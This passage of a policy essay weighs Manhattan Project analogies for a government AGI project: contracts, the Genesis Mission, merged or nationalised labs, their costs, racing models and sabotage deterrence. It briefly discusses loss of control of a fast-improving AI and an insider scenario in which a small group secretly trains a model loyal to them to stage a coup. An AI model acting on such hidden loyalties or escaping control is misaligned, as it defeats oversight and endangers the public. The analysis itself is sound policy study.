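A government that controls its weapons program can bargain with a rival over it. No American company had a nuclear weapon to test, so President Eisenhower could offer in August 1958 to suspend nuclear tests if the Soviet Union did the same. By early November the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped, and the pause lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

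An American president could not make the same promise about AI. The June order bars its own use as the basis for a licensing system, the accord has no penalties, and Lin's ruling shows that a lab can challenge informal punishment in court. The president would probably need a new law from Congress to bind the labs reliably.

Weak government control over American labs can keep Chinese labs racing even if China's leaders would like both countries to slow down. Suppose, using invented numbers, that China would gain 3 if labs in both countries slowed down, lose 2 if only its own did, and gain nothing without an agreement. It should agree only if it thinks there is more than a 40 percent chance that American labs will comply, and weak control lowers that chance.

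A government with strong control over a weapons program or lab can promise to restrain it, but other countries may not believe the promise. In the 1970s the Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly built the world's largest biological weapons program. Its government could hide the work because it controlled the laboratories, the scientists and the press. Secrecy would be harder for American AI labs, since their employees talk to journalists and their finances are increasingly public. Legal authority over the labs, combined with freedom for their staff to speak, might make an American promise more credible than either would alone.

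Weak control also lets companies influence the rules that are supposed to restrain them. The cut from 90 days to 30 is a small example, and Pillsbury (2026) notes that the White House reportedly edited the June order to meet the industry's concerns. Companies know more about their models than officials do, so some of their objections may be sound. But each lab also has an interest in rules that burden it less than they burden its competitors. General Groves's contractors could negotiate fees and liability, but not whether the government could inspect the plant.

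A government with weak control over its labs also cannot easily order them to speed up. The June order describes "global AI dominance" as something to enhance, and Trump had delayed signing it because he was concerned about America's lead. An administration with these views might well speed up the labs if it had full authority over them.

### Whether informal pressure is enough

The US government may have more influence over AI companies than its formal powers give it. AI executives reportedly believe that officials expect early access to advanced models and regular consultation before major releases, even though the June order makes participation voluntary. TechTarget points out that participation may be an unofficial requirement for companies with government contracts. Labs also want permits for data centres and power plants, and Nvidia needs licences to sell its best chips abroad, so their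 executives will usually take White House requests seriously. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) argues that the order, though voluntary, builds substantial institutions for testing models.

The Fable 5 restriction is good evidence for this view, because Anthropic limited access although it disagreed with the government's reasons. The dispute with the Pentagon is evidence against it, since Anthropic refused a direct demand from the defence secretary, lost its government business for a time, and still earned $17 billion in the third quarter. The company might have done much worse if Lin had not blocked Hegseth's ban within a month.

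Informal pressure seems to work best when the government asks for little, such as a few weeks of access. Slowing down for a year would be a much greater sacrifice for a lab, and its executives would want to know that their competitors had received the same request. They could not be sure of that from a private request, as they could from a published law.

It would also do little to reassure another country. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still asking the White House to publish its system for reviewing frontier models, so that Congress could see it while writing its own rules. Chinese officials would be even less able to find out what the labs had agreed to or whether they were complying.

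## Proposals for a government AGI project

People use the phrase "Manhattan Project for AGI" for plans that range from government contracts with existing labs to a single national laboratory. Some critics of the AI companies want the government to own the labs outright, for reasons other than winning a race.

### Contracts and priority orders

The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* was for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. All 12 members of the Commission, which advises Congress, approved the report.

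The Commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and did not ask for a state laboratory despite the program's name. Congress usually approves money one year at a time, so longer contracts would help a company that has to plan data centres years ahead. The Commission also wanted the defence secretary to give AI equipment a DX rating, the highest priority in the government's defence ordering system. A supplier that cannot fill every order on time must put DX-rated orders first, so a lab in the program could get scarce chips before its competitors. The Commission had no specific plan for funding the program, according to Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China*.

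Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that the program would have to use "contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project had also relied on contracts with industry. DuPont made plutonium for that project but could not keep it, whereas the Commission did not specify who would own an AGI. According to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, Katherine Mulligan, was asked in early 2026 whether the company's government contracts would oblige it to give the Defense Department access to an AGI, and she said no.

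The best argument for contracts is speed, since the labs already have the researchers and computers. Speed matters if, as Kuiken thought, the United States should assume that China could surprise it at any time. But contracts would give several competing labs more money without taking any of them out of the race. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, this makes a crowded race more dangerous.

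In *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025), the economist Sebastien Laye proposed giving the government a larger coordinating role. In the original Operation Warp Speed, the US government paid several companies to develop and manufacture Covid-19 vaccines. Laye's version would aim for an AI that makes AI research ten times as productive. The labs would still build the AI, while the government would set the goal and the tests, coordinate computing power, protect the labs from spies and fund a few ambitious projects.

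### What the Genesis Mission does

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025, amid comparisons with the Manhattan Project. The Energy Department, which inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons laboratories, runs it under Darío Gil, its under secretary for science. The mission aims to double American scientific productivity within a decade by using AI, so it is more about applying advanced AI than reaching AGI first.

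The Genesis Mission started 297 research projects at 369 institutions in its first year, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). One project, led by Brookhaven National Laboratory, aims to simulate up to a billion electricity-grid scenarios in a day. The department switched on a new supercomputer, Lux, at Oak Ridge, a former Manhattan Project site.

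Scientists are eager to take part. Graham (2026) reported in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* that a $293 million call for proposals in March 2026 drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks, and that the department announced another $159 million of awards in October.

*1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, but both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work in the department, which would cover two and a half days of Anthropic's spending at its third-quarter rate. Gil said the mission was "limited by funding". He also disputed reports that his office was diverting other research money to it,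 according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

The frontier labs take part as suppliers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and AMD were among the companies that pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). The best argument for this arrangement is that public researchers get frontier models without the government having to build or buy a lab. But it does not limit how fast the suppliers develop their next models.

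### One merged project

*The Project*, an essay in former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, describes a government effort much closer to the original Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the leading labs would more or less voluntarily merge. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power.

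Aschenbrenner thought the government could direct this project without literally nationalising the labs. It might form a joint venture with the labs and cloud companies and deal with them much as the Pentagon deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He suggested that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, because Congress had known so little about the Manhattan Project. Once the danger had passed, companies could sell civilian versions of the technology, as Boeing sold passenger jets after building bombers.

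His main argument was about security. He doubted that any private company could protect its model weights from a determined Chinese effort to steal them, whereas a government could vet and monitor researchers and guard the data centres. He also argued that no chief executive should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. Government security can also fail, as it did at Los Alamos, where Klaus Fuchs gave away the bomb's design despite the fences and censors.

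A merged project would also end the domestic race. Competing labs have to agree before they can safely slow down, but a single project could use part of its lead for safety research. Under Gan's formula for the racing hurdle, if three American labs race one foreign lab of equal strength, each will wait a month only if waiting cuts the hazard by about 12 percent. If the American labs merge and nothing else changes, the hurdle falls to about 4 percent.

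Military importance alone does not usually lead a government to take over an industry. Armies depend on steel, electricity and jet engines, but governments mostly buy these from companies and keep secret only what goes into particular weapons. If armies have to combine AI models with their own secret data and tools, governments could treat AI labs the same way. The case for a state project is stronger if a stolen model would be dangerous as soon as someone ran it.

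Aschenbrenner called his essay a forecast more than a recommendation. As of December 2026, the leading American labs were still separate and competing, but his forecast covers another year or two.

In a public question session on X in early 2026, around the time of OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon, Sam Altman wrote that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project". He added that this did not seem very likely, and that a close partnership between governments and companies was very important. The remark is interesting because Altman could lose control of his company under a government project, although the remark did not commit him to anything.

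Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a public-private partnership between the United States and its allies. The paper, posted online in July 2025, describes a gradual approach:

1. The partners agree on a pilot project and run it.
2. They increase their investment in light of the results.
3. They fold the remaining frontier projects into the partnership.
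4. They seek agreements with adversaries.

Access to advanced chips would encourage countries and companies to join. Belfield argues that a joint project would be more legitimate than one run by large technology companies or a single state, because more countries would have a say in it. A pilot would also let governments test whether they can run such a project before spending hundreds of billions on it. However, private labs would keep racing during the pilot, and bringing them into the project later would require their consent or a law.

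Belfield also argued for pooling computing power. By 2030, the largest training run might use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4 and need 5 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people. Belfield thought this would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, more than any start-up could raise. Since then Anthropic has raised about $259 billion, including its IPO, so lack of money is now a weaker reason for companies to join a public project.

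### Public ownership and its opposite

Supporters of public ownership often worry more about the companies' power than about China. In August 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders proposed in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the US government take over both companies if they fail in the financial markets. The proposal would split each company in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory, and the data centres would operate like electricity or water utilities, with strictly regulated fees. Staff would receive civil-service pay, and the government would not rescue investors.

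Schneier and Sanders propose a public AI program that would not race to build AGI, a pursuit they call fanciful and antisocial. They want new agencies to make AI useful to the public. They argue that Congress could oversee the work, the models could be open, and a public program would avoid duplicate training runs. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI labs, though none competes with the leading companies.

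In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman argues that the government should seize the AI companies now without compensating their owners. He calls this a "sovereignty question" because a few very rich people control a dangerous technology that is becoming part of the security services, and he thinks the public should control it instead. He suggests using the Defense Production Act to do this.

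People in other countries would have no vote on who runs an American national AGI project. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that such a project would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's people. He proposes leaving AGI development to one or more private companies whose shares people and governments around the world can buy.

In Bostrom's example, one country could own up to perhaps 20 percent of the company. Some classes of share could carry more votes than others, and countries might have to accept rules on responsible AI before their citizens could buy shares with more votes. The host government would regulate the company and could halt its work on safety grounds, but would promise never to nationalise it. A rival country with a large shareholding would have less to lose if the company won the race.

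Bostrom also compares the plans by their Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. If only Americans owned shares of a national project, and owned them equally, the coefficient would be 1 minus their share of the world's population (0.042), or about 0.96. He estimates that global stock ownership is slightly more equal, at 0.90 to 0.92. These figures describe wealth better than power. For example, anyone with a brokerage account can now buy Anthropic shares but cannot outvote its founders.

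A promise not to nationalise is also hard to keep, since a later Congress could repeal it. Bostrom suggests placing some of the company's data centres abroad to make a seizure more difficult. That would give the company more sites to protect from spies, and espionage is the problem Aschenbrenner wants a government project to solve.

### The price of buying or matching the leading labs

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" for private property it takes, which normally means the market price. A voluntary purchase would probably cost more, because buyers often have to offer shareholders a premium. The table assumes a premium of 30 percent.

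The government could instead build a lab of its own. The table estimates the cost from the average of Anthropic's and OpenAI's operating costs, which was $19.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $77 billion a year. It also prices Belfield's 5 gigawatts of computing at $50 billion a gigawatt, a rough industry figure from 2025.

| Option | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Take both labs at their latest valuations | $1.5 trillion (Anthropic) + $1.25 trillion (OpenAI) | $2.75 trillion |
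| Buy both labs at a 30% premium | $2.75 trillion × 1.3 | $3.6 trillion |
| Match one lab for four years at current costs | $19.2 billion × 16 quarters | $307 billion |
| Match one lab for four years if costs double each year | $77 billion × (1 + 2 + 4 + 8) | $1.2 trillion |
| Build 5 gigawatts of computing | 5 × $50 billion | $250 billion |

The last row overlaps with the two before it, because a lab's operating costs already include the computing power it rents.

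At $2.75 trillion, the two labs would cost nearly 9 percent of a year's GDP, compared with about 1 percent of one wartime year's GDP for the whole Manhattan Project. Congress would have to approve the purchase. It has just refused $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and the labs would cost more than 2,000 times as much.

The government would also acquire roughly $250 billion of Anthropic's cash, but it would have to honour or renegotiate $895 billion in commitments. It still would not own the other leading labs, Google DeepMind, Meta's AI division and xAI, which have no market price of their own and whose parent companies might refuse to sell them separately.

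A market crash would make the purchase much cheaper. If both valuations fell by 90 percent, the government could buy the two labs for $275 billion, not much more than the roughly $200 billion in research and development that Schneier and Sanders say Congress already manages. They have such a crash in mind, but investors still valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion three months after their essay appeared.

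A government could match one lab for far less than it would cost to buy two, but this would add a participant to the race instead of removing any. To end the domestic race, it would have to buy the existing labs, persuade them to merge or restrain them by law.

### Legal authority and staff

Ackerman's plan would face serious legal difficulties. The Defense Production Act once let the government requisition certain property if it paid the owners, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. Because the Supreme Court struck down Truman's seizure of the steel mills, a president would almost certainly need a new law to take over a lab.

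France had similar trouble over compensation in 1982, when President François Mitterrand's government nationalised several industrial groups and most of the large private banks. The Constitutional Council rejected the first version of the law, partly because the compensation for shareholders was too low, and the government had to offer more. Ackerman learned of these payments from a reader and wrote that he did not want to repeat them in the United States.

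Aschenbrenner's merger would need less compulsion, but the labs would still be subject to antitrust law. The Defense Production Act gives companies some antitrust protection when they cooperate under government-approved agreements. That might cover shared safety research, but probably not a merger of the country's leading AI companies. Many of Google DeepMind's researchers are in London, where the US government cannot order anyone to move to a secure site. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), so it could not carry out such a merger by itself.

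Even after a lawful takeover, researchers who disliked the new owner could resign. In early 2026, 100 OpenAI employees and 856 Google employees signed a letter urging their companies not to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. Some of the signers would probably refuse to work on a military project. The Washington Examiner article describes a workshop of six professional forecasters and five AI policy experts, who doubted that the government could run a large AI project directly, partly because so much of the talent works for private labs.

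Other researchers might not qualify, because American security clearances normally require citizenship and many researchers at the labs come from abroad. The Manhattan Project had foreign scientists too, but they had fewer places to go if they disliked the rules.

Pay is an easier problem, at least financially. The main federal pay scale stops at about $200,000 a year, far below what leading AI researchers earn. But paying 500 researchers $10 million a year each would cost $5 billion a year, less than a tenth of what it costs to run Anthropic. The government could get around civil-service pay limits by hiring a contractor to run the laboratory, as it did at Los Alamos. Schneier and Sanders reject such high salaries on principle and accept that some staff would leave.

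### The plans compared

The table runs from private ownership, through contracting and partnership, to full state ownership.

| Plan | Ownership | Funding | Staff | Direction | Existing labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's open global investment | Private, with shareholders worldwide | Investors | Company employees | Company boards, under government regulation | Stay private; might merge into one company |
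| Genesis Mission | Labs keep their models | Federal agencies, with donated tools and computing | National laboratories, universities and companies | Energy Department | Act as suppliers |
| The Commission's AGI program | Contracting; owner of the AGI not specified | Congress | Contractors' employees | Executive branch, through contracts | Stay separate and gain a large customer |
| Laye's Operation Warp Speed for AI | Contracting with central coordination | Government and companies | Mostly company employees | Government sets goals and tests | Stay separate |
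| Belfield's allied partnership | Public-private partnership | Allied governments and companies | Drawn from the partners | The partners jointly | Join in stages |
| Aschenbrenner's merged project | Joint venture under government leadership | Congress | A few hundred vetted researchers at a secure site | Officials confirmed by the Senate | Merge |
| Schneier and Sanders' public labs | Full public ownership, if the companies fail | Taxpayers and users of the data centres | Employees on civil-service pay | Public agencies, with oversight by Congress | Become public laboratories and utilities |
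| Ackerman's confiscation | Full state ownership, without compensation | Taxpayers | Not specified | Government | Pass to the state |

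## Whether a government project would restore the Cold War structure

Aschenbrenner's merged project would leave the United States with one laboratory building the most advanced AI. For most of the Cold War, each superpower had two laboratories designing nuclear weapons, and its armed services and missile builders also competed with one another. State ownership ended the private market for bombs, but organizations within each state still competed to supply them.

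### Livermore and Chelyabinsk-70

Edward Teller campaigned for a second American weapons laboratory, but the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, saw no need for one. Teller took his case to the Air Force, which considered sponsoring a laboratory itself. The Commission then gave in, and Livermore opened in September 1952.

Livermore's first two tests, in the spring of 1953, were embarrassing failures, and the first left much of its steel tower standing. The new laboratory needed missions of its own to justify its budget. At a Navy study in 1956, Teller promised a small, powerful warhead for submarine missiles within about five years, while Los Alamos made a more cautious offer. The Navy chose Livermore, and the first submarine armed with Polaris missiles went on patrol in November 1960. In the mid-1960s, engineers discovered that corrosion in a safety device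 would probably have stopped many of the warheads from exploding.

The Soviet government opened Chelyabinsk-70 in the Urals in 1955, partly as a backup in case Arzamas-16 was destroyed in an attack and partly to give the older laboratory a competitor. In 1962 the two laboratories planned to test hydrogen bombs of very similar design. Sakharov, who worked at Arzamas-16, thought one test was enough, because he expected the fallout from each to kill people around the world. He tried to persuade the responsible minister to cancel the second test, then called Khrushchev at the last minute, but both attempts failed. He recalled in his memoirs that he put his head down on his desk and wept. The laboratories had no commercial interest in the tests, but each still wanted to carry out its own.

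A second laboratory can also make weapons safer. Los Alamos and Livermore still check each other's assessments of the American stockpile, because each has the expertise to find the other's mistakes.

### Armed services, contractors and experts

In the mid-1950s the US Army and Air Force each developed a missile with a range of about 1,500 miles. Chrysler built the Army's Jupiter, and Douglas Aircraft built the Air Force's Thor. The Pentagon had meant to choose between them, but after Sputnik it bought both.

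The Soviet Union did much the same without private arms makers. Vladimir Chelomei and Mikhail Yangel ran rival missile design bureaus. Each had patrons in the leadership, and Chelomei had hired Khrushchev's son. When they proposed competing replacements for the same generation of missiles, the government paid for both and deployed them in the 1970s.

American contractors could also lobby Congress. President Carter cancelled production of the B-1 bomber in 1977, but its main contractor, Rockwell, had suppliers in 48 states, which gave many members of Congress local jobs to protect. President Reagan revived the bomber in 1981.

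Weapons work had also become more profitable since DuPont's one-dollar fee. Rockwell ran Rocky Flats, the government-owned plant in Colorado that made plutonium cores for bombs, and earned performance bonuses. In 1992 it pleaded guilty to environmental crimes there and paid an $18.5 million fine, less than the bonuses it had received.

Independent experts had mixed motives too. *Strange Stability* (2026), an essay on the historian Benjamin Wilson's book of the same name, describes Cold War scientists who advised the government and argued publicly for arms control while working privately for weapons makers. Their approach, which Wilson calls "development without deployment", let research continue on weapons that the country might never field.

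AI companies already lobby in a similar way. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how they promoted the idea of a race with China. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, attended President Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the next day ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America must win "the AI War". Wang may have believed this, but a government that agreed would also have more reason to buy from AI companies, and a national project would give them a much larger budget to compete for.

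### Two governments instead of three companies

Li Gan's formula for the racing hurdle, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, can illustrate how a merger might change the incentive to hurry. Gan designed it for labs in one country and left out foreign rivals, so applying it to two governments goes beyond its purpose.

The table uses Gan's values for the discount rate (r = 0.25 percent a month) and the value of a head start (κ = 7.5 percent a month). With two participants, the hurdle is 2r + κπ, or 0.5 + 7.5π percent a month, where π is the prize share.

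| Participants | What a loser keeps | Prize share π | Racing hurdle, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three American labs and one equal foreign lab | A quarter as much as the winner | 0.43 | 10.6% |
| Three American labs only | A quarter as much as the winner | 0.5 | 8.3% |
| One American project and one foreign project | A quarter as much as the winner | 0.6 | 5.0% |
| One American project and one foreign project | Nothing | 1 | 8.0% |

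The prize share changes in the first three rows because every participant keeps something even if it loses. With fewer participants, these guaranteed amounts make up less of the total, so the winner's prize makes up more. (If the prize share stayed at 0.5, the hurdle for two projects would be about 4 percent.)

In Gan's model, two participants with a hurdle of 5.0 percent put 11 percent of their computing power into research and run a 53 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent for three racing labs. At a hurdle of 8.0 percent, their risk would be just under 75 percent. A merger that removed two competitors could therefore leave the race almost as dangerous if it also led both governments to believe that the loser would be left with nothing.

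If the race between the three labs had also been winner-take-all, their hurdle would have been 15.8 percent, and merging would have cut it by about half. The merger does little good only if it makes defeat worse, for example by turning a commercial contest into a military one. Secrecy could have a similar effect, because a head start is worth more when rivals cannot copy it. In the third row, κ would have to rise from 7.5 to about 12.9 percent to bring the hurdle back to 8.3 percent.

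The formula also assumes that the two projects are equally advanced. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country with a follower six months behind. The follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because there would be less left to copy as the gap closed. A closed government project that leaked fewer ideas could pause for longer. But a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

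Two governments could also agree to pause together, but the agreement might not last. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheats can pull ahead and the less time the other has to respond. Each side must therefore monitor the other more closely, until monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's example, this happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about 32 months, and doubling it prevents any agreement from the start. Inspectors might find one national project easier to monitor than several companies, unless the government hid it as carefully as the Soviet Union hid Arzamas-16.

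*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also finds that verification slows the race during development but creates instability near the end, when a participant might break out of the agreement.

### The case against a single Western project

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, examines how racing, security and the concentration of power would be affected if Western countries combined their AGI efforts.

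A single project would have no Western competitors, but Forethought doubts that this would reduce racing by much. Teams inside the project could still compete, as Los Alamos and Livermore did under one owner. Regulation might restrain separate companies almost as well. Competition also gives companies some reasons to be careful, such as the chance to expose flaws in a rival's model or to win customers who want a safer one.

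The effect on a race with China is harder to predict. Pooling computing power could increase the American lead, which would leave more time for a pause. By the equations in Gan's takeoff model, a lab that tripled its computing power and spent the same share of it on research would finish in about 12.5 months instead of 18. But bureaucracy could reduce the time saved, and China might respond by merging its own labs. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China might also find it politically difficult to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

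A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to secure them, but it would also be a more valuable target for spies. Forethought thinks merging the companies' projects would probably do more to stop criminals and weaker states from stealing a model than to stop China, which has the skill and the motive to keep trying. The government could also help the companies improve their security without merging them.

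Forethought worries most about the concentration of power. If several companies have similar models, each has experts who might notice another company misusing its models, and each has to sell good models to keep its customers. A single project would have neither check. It could keep its best models to itself and would work closely with one president. A small group inside the project might secretly train a model to be loyal to them, which could help them stage a coup.

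Forethought concludes most firmly that nobody should be confident about whether centralisation would be good or bad. Its best guess is that centralisation would probably be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. It says this guess could be wrong if regulation failed to slow competing companies, if China could not keep up with a merged project, or if only a single project could achieve good security. Forethought also puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, and someone with a much higher estimate might accept more concentrated power to reduce racing.

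The case for a merger has grown stronger in one respect since 2024. Forethought judged it fairly feasible to regulate the harmful effects of racing among Western companies, but the White House Accord of 2026 still set no limit on the speed of development.

Aschenbrenner also responds to concerns about power, arguing that a private chief executive may answer to few people, while a government has courts, elections and a chain of command. This is a fair argument against leaving superintelligence with one company, but a weaker one against leaving it with several competing companies. Courts and elections also might not restrain a government that had a decisive technical advantage over everyone else. Forethought suggests a compromise in which a central project would only train basic models and test their safety, and private companies would adapt them and sell access.

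### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the main reasons for a national race to superintelligence but argue that they also make the race too dangerous. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to protect themselves.

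Three dangers follow from these assumptions:

1. **War.** A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeds.
2. **Loss of control.** To gain a decisive advantage before others catch up, an AI would probably have to improve very quickly. Researchers would then have little time to learn to control it, and an AI that could defeat any army would be especially dangerous if they failed.
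3. **Loss of democracy.** The few people in control of such an AI would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

A government would have to avoid all three to benefit from winning. For this reason Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies the prisoner's dilemma as a central part of the case for racing, and argues in response that when a country races, its opponents become more likely to race too.

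How much a country must trust the other side to hold back depends on the payoffs. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, a mutual race is worth 1, racing alone is worth 2 and holding back alone is worth 0. A country should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will. If mutual restraint is worth only 3, the chance must be more than one in two.

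Supporters of a national project reply that it could be disastrous for one country to hold back alone. Amodei has called for democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority", and Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy lead would give them time for safety work. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

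Katzke and Futerman accept that a rational government might build superintelligence in some circumstances. In their example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. The two outcomes would be equally bad, so the United States goes ahead. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building one to below 10 percent would reverse the decision, so the argument depends largely on whether the two countries can verify that neither is cheating.

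Roussel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a model of two states that can race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pause. Both race if they are almost level and fear defeat more than catastrophe, and both pause if they consider catastrophe bad enough. In between, pausing may depend on mutual trust, or the leader may pause while the follower races in the hope of overtaking it. A merger that widened the American lead might therefore make the United States more careful and China less so.

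Some scholars think a faster race could be stabilising. Sarah Kreps argues this in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites Kreps among writers who think AI might help leaders avoid miscalculation. But it warns that governments could find it hard to judge each other's AI, since they cannot count it as they count missiles, and two countries might go to war because each expected to win.

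### Inviting sabotage

Less than two months after his newspaper advertisement, Wang joined Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt in publishing a paper against a government Manhattan Project for AGI. According to Nolan (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*, they argued that such a project wrongly assumes that rivals would accept permanent inferiority. They expected a state making an aggressive bid for AI dominance to face "preventive sabotage by rivals", perhaps before its project succeeded.

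The 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy" describes a situation it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which the threat of sabotage against its AI projects would discourage each country from trying to dominate the others. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither side would start a nuclear war because the other could still retaliate.

The history of the atomic bomb offers some support for this prediction. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos trained in Britain blew up equipment at a plant that made heavy water for German nuclear research, but Britain and Germany were already at war. The Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear sites before the country's first test, but the United States let the test go ahead in 1964. The Soviet Union responded to the Manhattan Project by spying on it and building its own bomb.

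Supporters of a national project can reply that soldiers would protect it better than company guards. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* argues for an Army role by noting that Army engineers, military police and counterintelligence units built and guarded the Manhattan Project's secret cities. Soldiers could probably stop some intruders, but a rival might instead attack power lines or foreign chip factories beyond the guarded sites. Katzke and Futerman add that moving the work to a few secure sites would make it more vulnerable to a single attack.

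A rival could also sabotage private labs if it thought they were about to give the United States a decisive advantage. Keeping the labs private would reduce this risk only if the rival found their purpose less threatening than that of a government project.

### A cautious public entrant

A government could also build its own AI lab to make the race safer rather than to win it as fast as possible. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that "cautious public entry" makes society better off in some circumstances, even though adding participants usually increases risk in their model.

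A careful public lab could lower the risk of catastrophe because it would sometimes win in place of a careless private one. In a hypothetical example, a win by any private lab carries a 60 percent chance of catastrophe. A public lab then enters with a 20 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. The overall risk falls from 60 to 50 percent. If the private labs reacted by taking more risks, the chance of catastrophe from a private win would have to rise to 72.5 percent to cancel the benefit.

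According to UChicago Harris, the model suggests that private competitors would instead become more cautious, as they do when one company credibly commits to moving slowly. A firm has less reason to take risks to beat a careful rival, because a catastrophe is less likely if that rival wins.

The public lab would need enough computing power and talent to have a real chance of winning. UChicago Harris cites Switzerland as a country advancing a similar model, but Switzerland's public lab is too far behind the leading companies to affect them much. A lab with a real chance would cost far more, and Congress might not keep paying for it if it deliberately finished second. Legislators might also demand more speed after a Chinese breakthrough, and the careful lab would then start racing too. Livermore, a public laboratory the government added to an existing race, had to promise faster results to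 win work.

### How each government might read the other

In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that such nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and that the government needs more time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI.

Gibbons does find one useful similarity. An American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent, and the head of an AI company can make a release decision that might eventually harm millions of people. Some other nuclear powers require more than one person to approve an attack. A national AI project that answered only to the president would therefore move a dangerous decision from one person to another without requiring a second person's approval.

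The historian Adam Tooze raises a different objection in *Against historic normalization* (2026). He argues that people find Cold War analogies comforting because they know how the Cold War ended. The superpowers avoided nuclear war, but the AI race might not end as well.

Talk of a Manhattan Project can also alarm other governments. The Cairo Review warns that the United States and China each interpret the other's controls over AI labs as preparations for military use. Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that Washington would not let a company's values limit its use of an important technology. When American chief executives compare AI to nuclear weapons, Chinese officials may take this as a statement of government policy. American analysts make a similar inference when they describe Chinese labs as effectively nationalised.

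A Chinese commentary from China-US Focus, a website based in Hong Kong, expressed less alarm. It interpreted the Genesis Mission's comparison with the Manhattan Project as a sign that the United States wanted to lead the next technological revolution. But the mission is mostly about science, and a secret project to build superintelligence would be much harder to see as peaceful.

These suspicions affect what each side expects to lose in the two-government calculation. If both governments came to see the race as military, the hurdle would move from 5.0 percent towards 8.0 percent, even if neither had planned a weapon. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so an American project could create the opponent it was supposed to beat. Kuiken, who proposed the Commission's program, would answer that if the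 United States waited for proof that China was racing, it could find out too late.

The Cairo Review sees more promise in a suggestion by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, that the United States use its lead to create an international safety body that might include China. Beijing could easily regard safety rules written only by Americans as a way to hold China back.

### The five points of comparison

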